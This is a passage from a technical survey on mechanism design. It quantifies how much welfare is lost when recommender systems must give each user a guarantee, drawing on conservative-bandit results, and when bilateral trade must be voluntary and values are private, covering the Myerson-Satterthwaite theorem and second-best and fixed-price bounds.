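Because all the alternatives have the same expected reward, portfolios make no difference here, and the guarantee for each recommendation gives the same welfare as the guarantee on average. The delegate guarantee reduces welfare further. A delegate stops at the first reward above H/2, which averages 3H/4, so with very many options the ratio for the delegate guarantee is 4/3.

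### Other shapes

The same reasoning works for any distribution, although Bahar and colleagues do not carry it further than the uniform case. What follows is a consequence of their definitions. Suppose all the alternatives have the same distribution, with mean m, and the default has a slightly higher mean. The mechanism can try everything if the default's reward R turns out to be at most m, and nothing otherwise. Long-run welfare under the guarantee is therefore

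P(R > m) · E[R given R > m] + P(R ≤ m) · E[best of all options given R ≤ m].

Without the guarantee it is simply the expected value of the best option.

As the number of options grows, the first term stays fixed. If rewards have no upper limit, the expected best reward keeps growing, so eventually only the second term matters. The mechanism collects the best reward with probability P(R ≤ m), so the welfare ratio tends to 1/P(R ≤ m). When the default has essentially the same distribution as the alternatives, this limit is 1 divided by the chance that a reward falls below its own mean.

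In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a given reward falls by a constant factor with each added unit. The chance that a reward lies below the mean is 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, so the ratio tends to 1.58. The Pareto distribution is a common model of very unequal quantities such as wealth. With exponent 2, the chance that a reward exceeds a given level is inversely proportional to the square of that level. Three quarters of rewards then lie below the mean, so the ratio tends to 1.33.

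If a symmetric distribution has no upper limit, the ratio tends to 2, because half of its rewards fall below the mean. Such a distribution has no lower limit either, so it includes negative rewards. The 2020 model of Bahar and colleagues excludes these, but their 2025 model allows them.

How fast the ratio approaches its limit depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The table gives the ratio for a default and alternatives of the same kind. The bell curve has its mean five standard deviations above zero, so negative rewards are very rare.

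| Distribution of rewards | 10 options | 1,000 options | 1 million options | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Exponential | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.58 |
| Bell curve | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2 |

The bell curve has the highest limit, but its ratio is the lowest among the unbounded distributions at every size in the table. The best of a million draws from it is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, a gap smaller than the mean. If the distribution were shifted so that its mean was zero, the ratios would be 1.35, 1.60 and 1.72, and the limit would still be 2.

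Heavy tails make the ratio smaller in this setting. With a Pareto exponent of 3 the limit is 1.42, with 2 it is 1.33, and with 1.1, where a few rewards are enormous, it is 1.08. These rare rewards raise the mean far above an option's usual reward. The default is therefore usually worse than the alternatives' mean, so the mechanism can explore.

In the extreme case, every option's reward is either H or 0, and the default is slightly more likely than the others to give H. If the default's reward turns out to be H, no other option can beat it, and if it is 0, the mechanism can try all the others. Users end up with the best option in both cases, so the ratio is exactly 1.

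In Proposition 2, the alternatives were the same lotteries, but the default was certain to pay 1, and the ratio approached H. Only the default differed between the two cases.

The formula gives the same contrast in the exponential case. If a default with a certain reward of 1 replaces the exponential one, and each alternative's mean is just below 1, the chance that R is at most m is zero, so users get 1 forever. The welfare ratio then rises from 1.16 to 2.8 with ten options, and from 1.37 to 7.5 with a thousand.

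Under the formula, the loss is small only if the default's reward is often below m, the alternatives' expected reward. A default whose reward is almost always slightly above m, offset by a rare, very low reward, causes nearly as much loss as a default with a certain reward. If the default's reward falls below m only one time in a hundred and the alternatives' rewards are unbounded, the ratio tends to 100.

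### When the default has a clear lead

So far the default has been only slightly better than the alternatives beforehand. A clear lead makes a disappointing R less likely, which restricts exploration, but it also makes the alternatives less likely to beat R, so there is less to gain from exploring them.

With unbounded rewards and many options, the first effect is larger. If the default's reward is exponential with mean 2 and the alternatives' rewards are exponential with mean 1, the default's reward is at most 1 with probability 1 − e^(−1/2), about 0.39. The ratio tends to the reciprocal, 2.54, compared with 1.58 when the means are nearly equal. For normally distributed rewards with equal variance, raising the default's mean one standard deviation above the alternatives' mean increases the limit from 2 to 6.3.

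With evenly spread rewards, the second effect wins. Let the default's reward lie between 0 and 1 and the rewards of very many alternatives lie between 0 and some lower maximum a. Without the guarantee, users get a whenever the default pays less than a, and the default's reward otherwise, which averages (1 + a²)/2. The guarantee blocks exploration when R lies between a/2 and a, and that costs a²/8 on average. The ratio is therefore

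(1 + a²)/(1 + ¾a²).

This ratio equals 8/7 when a is 1, about 1.08 when a is 2/3, and about 1.05 when a is 1/2. The earlier example with rewards up to 30, 20 and 10 had an even lower ratio, 1.015, partly because it had only two alternatives.

A modest ceiling on rewards therefore protects welfare even if the default disappoints no one. If the best alternative could improve on the default by at most 10 percent, the guarantee cannot raise the welfare ratio above 1.1, since everyone still gets at least the default's reward. This is probably the more relevant protection for a navigation app choosing among routes whose travel times differ by a few minutes. It is weaker for a service that recommends music or careers, where an untried option could be far better than the familiar one.

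### How a mix of prospects helps

When the alternatives have different means, the default's reward R no longer determines the outcome for all of them at once. If R falls between the means, the mechanism can use portfolios that mix alternatives with means below R and alternatives with means above it. A single success then lets the mechanism try all the remaining alternatives.

Exploration therefore reaches a dead end only if every option the mechanism tries is no better than the default. Suppose the default has a known reward of 0, and the reward of each other option is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One of these options is good, with a mean of 1, and a very large number are poor, with means of −1. If the mechanism tries only the good option, that option fails to beat the default 15.9 percent of the time, and exploration then ends.

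The best portfolio instead gives equal weight to the good prospect and one of the poor ones, so that the user's expected reward is exactly 0. Half the time it draws the poor option, which has a 15.9 percent chance of beating the default and making all the other options available. If it fails, the good prospect is still available for a new portfolio. Over all possible sequences, the chance of a dead end falls from 15.9 to 13.7 percent.

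Further good prospects reduce it much more than the portfolios do.

| Good prospects | Dead end if the mechanism tries them alone first | Dead end with portfolios | Limit of the welfare ratio with portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.7% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.003 |

The last column gives the limit as the number of poor options grows, which is 1 divided by the chance of avoiding a dead end. The guarantee for each recommendation does far worse in this example. It never allows a poor option, because each one has a lower average reward than the default. As the number of poor options grows, the best reward among them grows without limit, so the welfare ratio for this guarantee does too.

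In their 2025 paper, Bahar and colleagues use a smaller example of this kind to show how much the order of trials matters. The default pays 0, and four options have normally distributed rewards with means 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mechanism tries the two options with positive means outright and both fail, it can never try the other two.

They say this outcome has non-negligible probability, but it is rare and little welfare is at stake. Both prospects fail about 0.36 percent of the time, and the two poor options are then unlikely to give large rewards. The loss is about 0.015 percent of long-run welfare, or about 0.003 percent with the best order of trials. Their algorithm for choosing portfolios matters most when good prospects are scarce and the poor ones might have large rewards.

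These good prospects exist only relative to a default whose reward has proved low, so everything still depends on how often the default disappoints.

### What "typical" can mean

A claim that the guarantee usually reduces welfare only a little could rest on three kinds of evidence, and they support different conclusions.

The proofs and calculations above are exact, but they apply only to particular families of distributions, often chosen to keep the mathematics manageable. Proposition 7 assumes that rewards are evenly spread and that a familiar option is as uncertain as an unfamiliar one, but it does not show that real options are like this. The second assumption is doubtful for most recommender systems. People usually know their default well, so it is closer to the sure default of Proposition 2 than to the uncertain default of Proposition 7.

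Simulations can cover more complicated problems and algorithms, but someone still has to choose the reward distributions. Observed rewards can replace that choice. However, computing a welfare ratio requires knowing how good every option would have been, and ordinary records from a recommender system do not include rewards for options nobody tried.

Most of the simulations and the one data set described below come from work on *conservative bandits*. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any time. The learner's total expected reward so far must always be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned, which is 90 percent when α = 0.1.

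This condition differs from an individual guarantee in two ways. It protects the running total, so a few users can do badly if others have done well. It also allows a tolerance, α, which makes learning possible. Each use of the default yields more reward than the condition requires, and the learner can use the surplus for trials.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, a standard method that always picks the option with the highest plausible reward given the data so far. Before making that choice, Conservative UCB checks that the total reward would still meet the condition if each option had its lowest plausible reward. Otherwise, it uses the default.

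Suppose the default has an average reward of 0.5 and α is 0.1. The condition requires 0.45 per round, so each use of the default adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untried option might give a reward as low as 0, which would reduce the surplus by 0.45. The algorithm therefore has to use the default nine times before it first tries another option.

Researchers in this area measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best option in every round. Wu and colleagues prove that the condition increases UCB's regret by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This amount is roughly proportional to the number of alternatives divided by the product of α and the default's reward. They also prove that some such increase is unavoidable in the worst case. Regret per round still tends to zero, so the long-run welfare ratio is 1.

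The added regret grows as α shrinks. Wu and colleagues call the problem trivially hard when α is so small that the total loss allowed for exploring stays constant however long the run is. At α = 0, the learner builds up no surplus by using the default.

In Bahar and colleagues' model, allowing a tolerance in individual guarantees can also reduce the welfare loss, but how much depends on the reward distribution. In the construction for Proposition 2, with H = 10 and an expected reward of 0.99 for each long shot, promising each user an expected reward of at least 99 percent of the default's would let the mechanism try everything. The welfare ratio would fall from about 6.5 to 1. With evenly spread rewards and very many options, a tolerance helps far less. Even a 10 percent tolerance raises the largest R at which the mechanism can explore only from 0.5H to about 0.56H, and lowers the ratio from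 1.14 to 1.11.

### Simulations of conservative learning

Wu and colleagues simulate a default with a mean reward of 0.5 and four alternatives with means of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. They vary α with the length fixed at 10,000 rounds, and separately vary the length with α fixed at 0.1. Regret increases as the condition becomes stricter, but over long runs Conservative UCB becomes nearly as good as ordinary UCB.

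The chosen problem limits the size of the loss. Even a learner that always used the default would earn 0.5 per round, compared with 0.6 for the best option, a welfare ratio of 1.2.

The simulations in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) have a similar limit. They use ten options that pay either 1 or nothing, with each option's chance of paying 1 drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75. The fourth-best option is the default, and α is 0.05. On average, the best option pays about 0.70 and the fourth-best about 0.57, so never exploring would give a ratio of about 1.24.

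Their most useful comparison separates the effect of the condition from the effect of uncertainty about whether the learner meets it. They run a version of Conservative UCB that uses the true average rewards to check the condition, but not to choose what to explore. Its regret is almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB, while the regret of the ordinary version is much higher. In this setting, most of the loss comes from the extra caution required when the learner's past performance is uncertain.

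Garcelon and colleagues reduce that caution in two ways. They use the rewards received to estimate the total more tightly, and when UCB's first choice fails the check, they let the algorithm choose another promising option that passes. On the problem where their method had the smallest advantage, out of 70 generated, the two changes together reduce regret by more than 51 percent over a million rounds compared with Conservative UCB.

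Bahar and colleagues' model has no noise, so their welfare ratios measure only the loss from the guarantee. A real system with noisy rewards would also lose welfare by being cautious about that noise.

According to *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extends the problem to options described by features, the added regret is smaller when the default is close to the best option, because falling back on it then loses little. Garcelon and colleagues observe that a strong default also leaves less room for exploration that outperforms it.

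*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows each user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. The better item of each pair is scored by its chance of being preferred to the best item available. The learner must always keep the total of these scores at or above 1 − α times the total for a trusted baseline.

When a proposed pair could break the condition, the algorithms instead show the baseline with an item chosen for what the comparison would reveal. This pair meets the condition whatever the second item is, because only the better item counts. Like a portfolio, the pair includes a safe option so that it can also include an uncertain one, but the user sees both.

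Each configuration runs for 10,000 rounds on 50 randomly generated problems. The configuration with the simpler reward structure has 50 items, 14 percent of which are better than the baseline, and sets α to 0.05. In it, the constrained learner's regret is 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. Always showing the baseline gives 3.5 times the constrained learner's regret. The unconstrained learner breaks the condition for roughly the first 100 rounds, when its total score falls to 84 percent of the baseline's.

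In the other configuration, with 40 items, a stricter α of 0.02 and a more complex reward structure, the constrained learner's regret is 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's. This ratio is largest when α is small or there are many items. When α is at least 0.05 or there are only 10 items, the constrained learner does at least as well as the unconstrained one.

The constrained learner's regret is 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's, but this is not a welfare ratio. Over 10,000 rounds, the unconstrained learner's total regret is 464.5, or about 0.05 per round, and the constrained learner's is about 0.12 per round. Turning these into a welfare ratio would require knowing how much utility the best item gives, and utility in this model has no fixed zero, since adding a constant to every item's utility changes no preference. In theory, the gap is also temporary for the simpler reward structure,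 where Deb and colleagues prove that the condition adds a fixed amount of regret regardless of the number of rounds.

### Evidence from data

Garcelon and colleagues also test their algorithms on the Jester data set, in which 73,421 people rated jokes on a scale from −10 to 10. They keep 40 jokes and the 19,181 people who rated all of them, so no ratings are missing. They treat each of 100 randomly chosen people as a new user whose tastes the system has to learn, and simulate five runs per person. The default is the person's tenth-favorite joke, α is 0.01, and each run lasts 100,000 rounds.

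Their algorithm has less than half the regret of the earlier conservative method for problems of this kind. When the learner has to meet the condition only at checkpoints, its regret gets closer to that of an unconstrained learner as the checkpoints become rarer. The experiment uses real people's tastes but simulates the interaction, adding artificial noise to each rating and giving the same person 100,000 recommendations. It compares algorithms and does not estimate how much a working service would lose by giving each user a guarantee.

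In *Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024) limit the share of unsatisfactory recommendations that each user receives over their whole history with a platform. This guarantee falls between a promise about the running total and a promise about every recommendation. When the platform knows what users give up by following its recommendations, the algorithm's regret is at most a constant plus a term that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per user approaches zero in the long run, as in conservative bandits. The guarantee still allows some bad recommendations, while the rule that Bahar and colleagues study allows none that are bad on average.

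There is little evidence about that stricter rule outside the theory. In their 2025 paper, Bahar and colleagues note that most related work on safe exploration constrains the total reward over the whole run, and they cite one exception that constrains the reward in every round. Deb and colleagues leave for future work a version of their problem that applies the condition to each pair. None of the experiments described here measures the welfare ratio for a zero-tolerance guarantee to each user, either on real rewards or in a live system.

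The conservative experiments cannot fill that gap, because their learners can always accumulate enough reward for another trial. Under the stricter rule, a good and reliable default stops exploration permanently. Filling the gap would require measuring how often people's defaults turn out worse than the alternatives' expected reward, and how much better the best alternative is when the default is not worse. The second measurement requires trying alternatives on people whose defaults are good, which the guarantee forbids. A service could get it only from users who had agreed to explore, or from records that predate the guarantee.

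## How much is lost when trade must be voluntary and values are private?

The recommender systems in the last two sections lacked information about their options. In a negotiation, the participants hold the missing information and may gain by hiding it, as Ana could by exaggerating her default. If a buyer and a seller both hide what they know, they can miss a sale that would have benefited both.

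The simplest version of this problem, *bilateral trade*, has one seller, one buyer and one object. The object is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer. The seller gives up s by selling, so s is also the seller's cost. A sale creates *gains from trade* of b − s whatever the price, because the price only moves money between the two people. The first best is therefore a sale whenever b exceeds s. Each person knows their own value, while the other person and the designer know only the probability distribution it is drawn from. The two values are independent.

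The default is no sale. The individual guarantee is interim individual rationality, which means that each person, knowing their own value but not the other's, expects not to lose by taking part. The mechanism must also balance its budget, so the seller cannot receive more than the buyer pays. It must be Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is each person's best choice on average over the other's possible values, provided the other is also honest.

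### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range can occur. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism can then reach the first best if honest reporting must be an equilibrium, neither person can expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider subsidizes the trade. The theorem covers every form of bargaining, including ordinary haggling, because a designer could ask both people for their values and play their equilibrium strategies for them. Lying to the designer would be equivalent to departing from one's equilibrium strategy in the original game, so nobody gains by it.

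The proof compares the gains people must receive to be honest with the gains trade creates. Suppose a buyer with value 0.60 claims 0.59. They would have the same chance of a sale and the same expected payment as a buyer whose value is 0.59, but the object would be worth 0.01 more to them. For honesty to be worthwhile, the 0.60 buyer's expected gain must therefore exceed the 0.59 buyer's by at least 0.01 times the 0.59 buyer's chance of getting the object. Adding up such steps shows that a buyer's expected gain, called an *information rent*, rises with their value at a rate equal to their chance of a sale. A seller's expected gain rises in the same way as their cost falls.

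Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each drawn independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under the first best, a buyer with value b buys with probability b and must expect a gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. A seller with cost s sells with probability 1 − s and must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3 on average, but first-best trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

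For distributions in general, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that the smallest subsidy that would make the first best possible is

∫ P(b > t) · P(s < t) dt,

with t running over the overlap of the two ranges. If t runs over all values instead, the same integral gives the first-best gains, because a sale contributes at every t between s and b. When the two ranges coincide, the subsidy therefore has to be as large as the gains themselves.

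The theorem depends on values being spread continuously over the range where the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap. In a counterexample from the same paper, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. The only worthwhile sale is between a seller with cost 1 and a buyer with value 3, and both would accept a price of 2.

### If people had to take part

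Without the participation guarantee, the first best is attainable. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) constructs a mechanism that is efficient, incentive compatible and budget balanced. It is called the *expected-externality mechanism* because each participant receives a payment equal to the benefit that the others can expect from that participant's report. This makes participants take account of one another's utility, so it is in their interest to report honestly. The other participants fund each payment equally, so the payments sum to zero.

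With uniform values, a seller facing a buyer who reports b keeps the object whenever s is above b, which is worth (1 − b²)/2 to the seller on average. A buyer facing a seller who reports s gets (1 − s²)/2 from the object on average. The buyer receives the first amount and pays the second, so the buyer's net payment to the seller is (b² − s²)/2, whether or not a sale takes place. If this is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer with value b who reports r expects a payoff of br − r²/2 + 1/6, which is highest when r = b.

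A seller whose cost is 1 never sells under this mechanism but expects to pay the buyer 1/3, so that seller would rather not participate. Adding a fixed payment of 1/4 from the buyer to the seller splits the largest expected loss evenly between the two sides. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 then expect to lose, by at most 1/12 each. No fixed payment can make everyone willing to participate, because the expected gains of the lowest-value buyer and the highest-cost seller always sum to −1/6, a shortfall equal to the missing subsidy.

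Before learning their own values, the buyer and the seller each expect to gain 1/12, including the fixed payment, so both would agree to the mechanism. A guarantee at this ex ante stage does not reduce welfare here. The loss arises only because people decide whether to take part after learning that their own value is unpromising.

When participation is compulsory, a mechanism can achieve the first best while being incentive compatible and balancing its budget. The ratio of first-best to second-best gains therefore measures only the loss caused by the participation guarantee. This relies on values being independent, although d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove a similar result for a wider class of beliefs when each person has finitely many possible values. It also relies on the Bayesian form of incentive compatibility. If honesty must instead be a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice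 whatever the other person does, an efficient mechanism usually cannot balance its budget even when participation is compulsory.

### The second best with uniform values

Myerson and Satterthwaite also compute the second best for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The three requirements together imply that b − s must average at least 1/2 over completed sales, but under the first best it averages only 1/3. Raising the average requires excluding some sales, and excluding those with the smallest gains sacrifices the least welfare. If sales take place only when b exceeds s by at least d, the average difference is (1 + 2d)/3, which reaches 1/2 at d = 1/4.

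Under the second best, trade therefore occurs only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Expected gains are 9/64, compared with 1/6 under the first best, so the first best yields 32/27, or about 1.19, times as much. Sales take place in 9/32 of meetings instead of 1/2, so 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, but those sales would have produced only 16 percent of the first-best gains.

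A simple haggling game reaches this optimum. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, a seller with cost s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer offers 0.483, so they don't trade. Every sale has a price between s and b. An ex post guarantee, which promises that nobody will regret a sale afterwards, would therefore not reduce the gains any further in this case.

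### Gains and welfare are different yardsticks

Total welfare also counts the value of the object to a seller who keeps it. With uniform values, this adds the seller's average value of 1/2 to the gains from trade under every mechanism. First-best welfare is therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and second-best welfare is 1/2 + 9/64 = 41/64. The ratio of the two is 128/123, or about 1.04, while the ratio of gains from trade is about 1.19.

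| Mechanism, uniform values | Sale takes place when | Expected gains | Share of first-best gains | Share of first-best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | b > s | 1/6 | 100% | 100% |
| Second best | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | 96% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s ≤ 1/2 ≤ b | 1/8 | 75% | 94% |
| Seller makes one final offer | b ≥ (1 + s)/2 | 1/8 | 75% | 94% |
| Broker maximizes own profit | b ≥ s + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% | 88% |
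| No trade at all | never | 0 | 0% | 75% |

A ban on trade would thus achieve three quarters of the possible welfare but none of the possible gains. The welfare ratio, like any ratio of totals, also depends on where the scale starts. If both welfare totals were 1 higher, their ratio would fall from 1.04 to 1.02, while the ratio of gains would stay at 1.19.

A mechanism that always achieves a given share of the first-best gains from trade, such as half, also achieves at least that share of first-best welfare. This is because welfare equals the gains plus the seller's initial value, which is non-negative and the same in both cases. A bound on welfare does not imply the same bound on gains, so a 0.75 share of welfare cannot be compared with a 0.5 share of gains. Gains measure the loss from the guarantee more directly because they count only the improvement over no trade.

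### The worst case for gains

For almost forty years after the impossibility theorem, nobody knew whether the second best could fall to an arbitrarily small share of the first-best gains. Results on fixed prices did not rule this out, because Blumrosen and Dobzinski had found distributions for which even the best fixed price captures an arbitrarily small share. Worthwhile sales must be rare in those cases, since *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) gives a price that secures at least r/2 of the gains, where r is the probability that a sale is worthwhile.

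Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021) settled the question in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* by letting the buyer or the seller name the price. Fix a seller's cost c, and let m be the median value among buyers whose values are above c. Buyers with values above m account for at least half of the gains. Selling to one of them, with value b, yields a gain of b − c, which is the sum of m − c and b − m. The seller could secure the first part by asking for m, which all these buyers would accept, so a mechanism in which the seller names the price does at least as well. By repeatedly halving the group of buyers, Deng and colleagues show that a mechanism in which the buyer names the price gets at least a quarter of the second part.

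The first-best gains are therefore at most twice the gains from the seller's offer plus eight times those from the buyer's offer, so the better of the two offers achieves at least a tenth of the first best. Splitting the buyers at a different point improves the ratio from 10 to 8.23. Fei reduced it to 3.15 in 2022, and Blumrosen and Mizrahi showed by example that it cannot go below e/2, about 1.36.

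Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, settled the worst-case ratio of first-best to second-best gains at exactly 2. The second best always achieves at least half of the first-best gains, and no larger share can be guaranteed for all distributions.

For any number α ≥ 0, their proof scores a trading rule by its expected gains plus α times the largest budget surplus it can produce, where a deficit counts as a negative surplus. The second-best gains equal the minimum, over all α, of the highest score any rule can reach. To show that the second-best gains are at least half the first-best gains, it is therefore enough to find, for every α, a rule that scores at least half the first-best gains, even if that rule runs a deficit.

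For a given seller distribution, Liu and colleagues look for one rule that passes this test against every buyer distribution. Since a buyer distribution could put all its weight on a single value, the test becomes a separate inequality for each buyer value. They build the rule from the lowest buyer value upwards. At each value they copy the rule from the value below, and if the inequality fails, they add sales by the lowest-cost sellers until it holds. Every sale to a low-value buyer raises the information rent owed to all higher-value buyers, so a correction at one value could make a later inequality impossible to satisfy. To rule this out, they suppose that the construction fails for some seller distribution and take the shortest such case. They then show that a still shorter case would also fail, a contradiction.

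The example showing that the bound is tight uses mirrored distributions for the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The seller's cost is nearly always close to 1 and the buyer's value nearly always close to 0, so most pairs have nothing to gain from trade. With a small probability the seller's cost is exactly 0, and with the same probability the buyer's value is exactly 1. Only trade between these two extreme types brings in more money than it costs in information rents. The second-best mechanism uses that surplus to fund trades in which only one person is an extreme type. A seller with cost 0 sells to any buyer whose value is above a threshold, and a buyer with value 1 buys from any seller whose cost is below the mirrored threshold. This leaves no money for trades between a seller with a low but positive cost and a buyer with a high value below 1. In the limit, these missing trades account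 for half of the first-best gains.

The size of the loss in this example depends on the tails of the distributions. The chance that the buyer's value exceeds b falls roughly in proportion to 1/b^k, for some k below 1. In the limit as ordinary values crowd towards the two ends, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives the second best 64 percent of the gains for k = 0.5, 54 percent for k = 0.75 and 51 percent for k = 0.9. If k is 1, however, the share in the same limit is 100 percent. A near-worst case therefore requires a particular kind of distribution, and a small change in its shape can remove the loss.

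The second-best mechanism may be complicated and tailored to the exact distributions of values. The *random-offerer mechanism* is simpler: a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It achieves at least half of the second-best gains and, as *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports, at least 1/e of the first-best gains, about 37 percent. In the worst known example it achieves about 44 percent of the first-best gains, so using this simpler mechanism can lose gains beyond those lost to the guarantee itself. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-half bound on second-best gains to markets with many buyers and sellers.

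### The worst case for welfare

Most work on welfare has studied a single fixed price, which the buyer and seller can each accept or refuse. A fixed price makes honesty a dominant strategy and ensures that nobody loses by trading. Fixed-price mechanisms are essentially the only ones that do both with a balanced budget. The price cannot depend on either person's report, because the seller would report whatever raised it and the buyer whatever lowered it. A fixed price also works when the buyer and seller misjudge each other's distributions, whereas a Bayesian mechanism may fail if one of them is slightly wrong.

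Blumrosen and Dobzinski first showed that the best fixed price always achieves at least half of first-best welfare, and later work raised that share. Giambartolomei and de Keijzer (2026), in *On the Approximation Ratio of Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanisms*, placed the guaranteed share between 0.7292 and 0.73805. Later that year, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, gave a computer-checked proof that it is exactly 0.738024..., a worst-case welfare ratio of about 1.355.

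The hardest cases pair a buyer whose value is almost always ordinary, but very occasionally enormous, with a seller whose costs spread over the ordinary range and somewhat above it. If the price is low enough for the buyer to accept at an ordinary value, it excludes every seller with a higher cost. A high price lets every seller trade when the buyer's value is enormous, but loses the trades at ordinary values. As the enormous value becomes rarer and larger, the share of the maximum possible welfare achieved by the best price approaches 0.738 but never reaches it.

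Lin and colleagues also find the exact worst case for each ratio of first-best gains to the seller's average initial value. Adding that value to both the achieved and the first-best gains converts their results from gains to welfare.

| First-best gains divided by seller's initial value | Worst-case share of gains, best fixed price | Same case as a share of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 64% | 74% |
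| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 99% |

As the gains from trade shrink relative to the seller's value for the item, a fixed price achieves a larger share of the possible welfare but a smaller share of the possible gains. The share of gains falls to zero, though only at a logarithmic rate. This is why fixed prices can guarantee 74 percent of welfare but no positive share of the gains.

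Some of the loss under a fixed price comes from requiring dominant strategies rather than from guaranteeing voluntary participation. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) relaxes this requirement for the buyer, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer no lower than a *reserve price* set by the designer. The seller still has a dominant strategy, which is to accept any offer that covers the cost. Without a reserve, the buyer offers too little, risking refusal to get a better price, and the mechanism guarantees only 1 − 1/e of welfare, about 0.632. Raising the reserve limits how little high-value buyers can offer, but it also excludes buyers whose values fall below it.

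Dobzinski and Shaulker show that there is always a reserve on the buyer's offer that secures at least 0.746 of first-best welfare, more than any fixed price can guarantee. If the designer knows only the seller's distribution, a suitable reserve still secures 0.71 for every possible buyer value. These worst-case improvements need not appear in ordinary cases. With uniform values, for example, the buyer's offer yields gains of 1/8 with or without a reserve of up to 1/2. The best share of welfare that a Bayesian mechanism can guarantee is unknown, but for mechanisms without lotteries it cannot exceed 0.89.

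### Distributions that reduce the loss

The worst cases for gains and for welfare both rely on buyers who occasionally have a value far above the usual one. A common condition, called a *monotone hazard rate*, excludes such buyers. The *hazard rate* of a buyer's distribution at x is f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f is the density and F(x) is the probability that the value is at most x. It measures how quickly buyers willing to pay x drop out as the price rises just above x. The condition requires that this rate never fall as x rises.

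Uniform values between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition because their rate, 1/(1 − x), rises with x. The exponential distribution just satisfies it because its rate is constant. A Pareto distribution does not, because its rate falls as x rises. Under that distribution, someone willing to pay a large amount is likely to be willing to pay much more.

Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, prove that if the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, the second best achieves at least 0.7249 of the first-best gains, whatever the seller's distribution, and that this bound is tight. A condition on the buyer's distribution alone therefore lowers the worst-case ratio of first-best to second-best gains from 2 to 1.38. Earlier results had placed the worst-case share between 1/(e − 1), about 0.58, and 2/e, about 0.74.

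The lower of those earlier figures came from letting the seller name the price, and a small example shows why that mechanism falls short. Suppose the buyer's value is exponential with mean 1, except that any value above 1 counts as 1, and the object is worth nothing to the seller. The first-best gains are the buyer's average value, 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The seller earns most by asking for 1, which the buyer accepts with probability 1/e, so the gains are 0.37, or 58 percent of the first-best. A designer could obtain all the gains by setting a price of 0, so the whole loss comes from the seller's pursuit of profit rather than from the participation guarantee.

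Limiting the number of possible values also reduces the worst-case loss. Liu, Qin and Wang show that when the buyer has only two possible values, the second best achieves at least 8/9 of the gains from trade if the seller also has two, and at least 27/32 if the seller has three. The guaranteed share falls towards 4/5 as the number of possible seller values grows.

| What the designer knows about the distributions | Guaranteed share of first-best gains under the second best | Worst-case ratio |
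|---|---|---|
| Independent, nothing more | 0.5 | 2 |
| Buyer has a monotone hazard rate | 0.7249 | 1.38 |
| Buyer has two possible values | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Buyer and seller each have two possible values | 0.889 | 1.125 |

Other conditions make even a fixed price reliable. McAfee showed in 2008 that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, any fixed price between the two medians secures at least half the first-best gains. If the two distributions are identical, the best fixed price guarantees (2 + √2)/4 of welfare, or about 0.854, compared with 0.738 when the distributions can differ.

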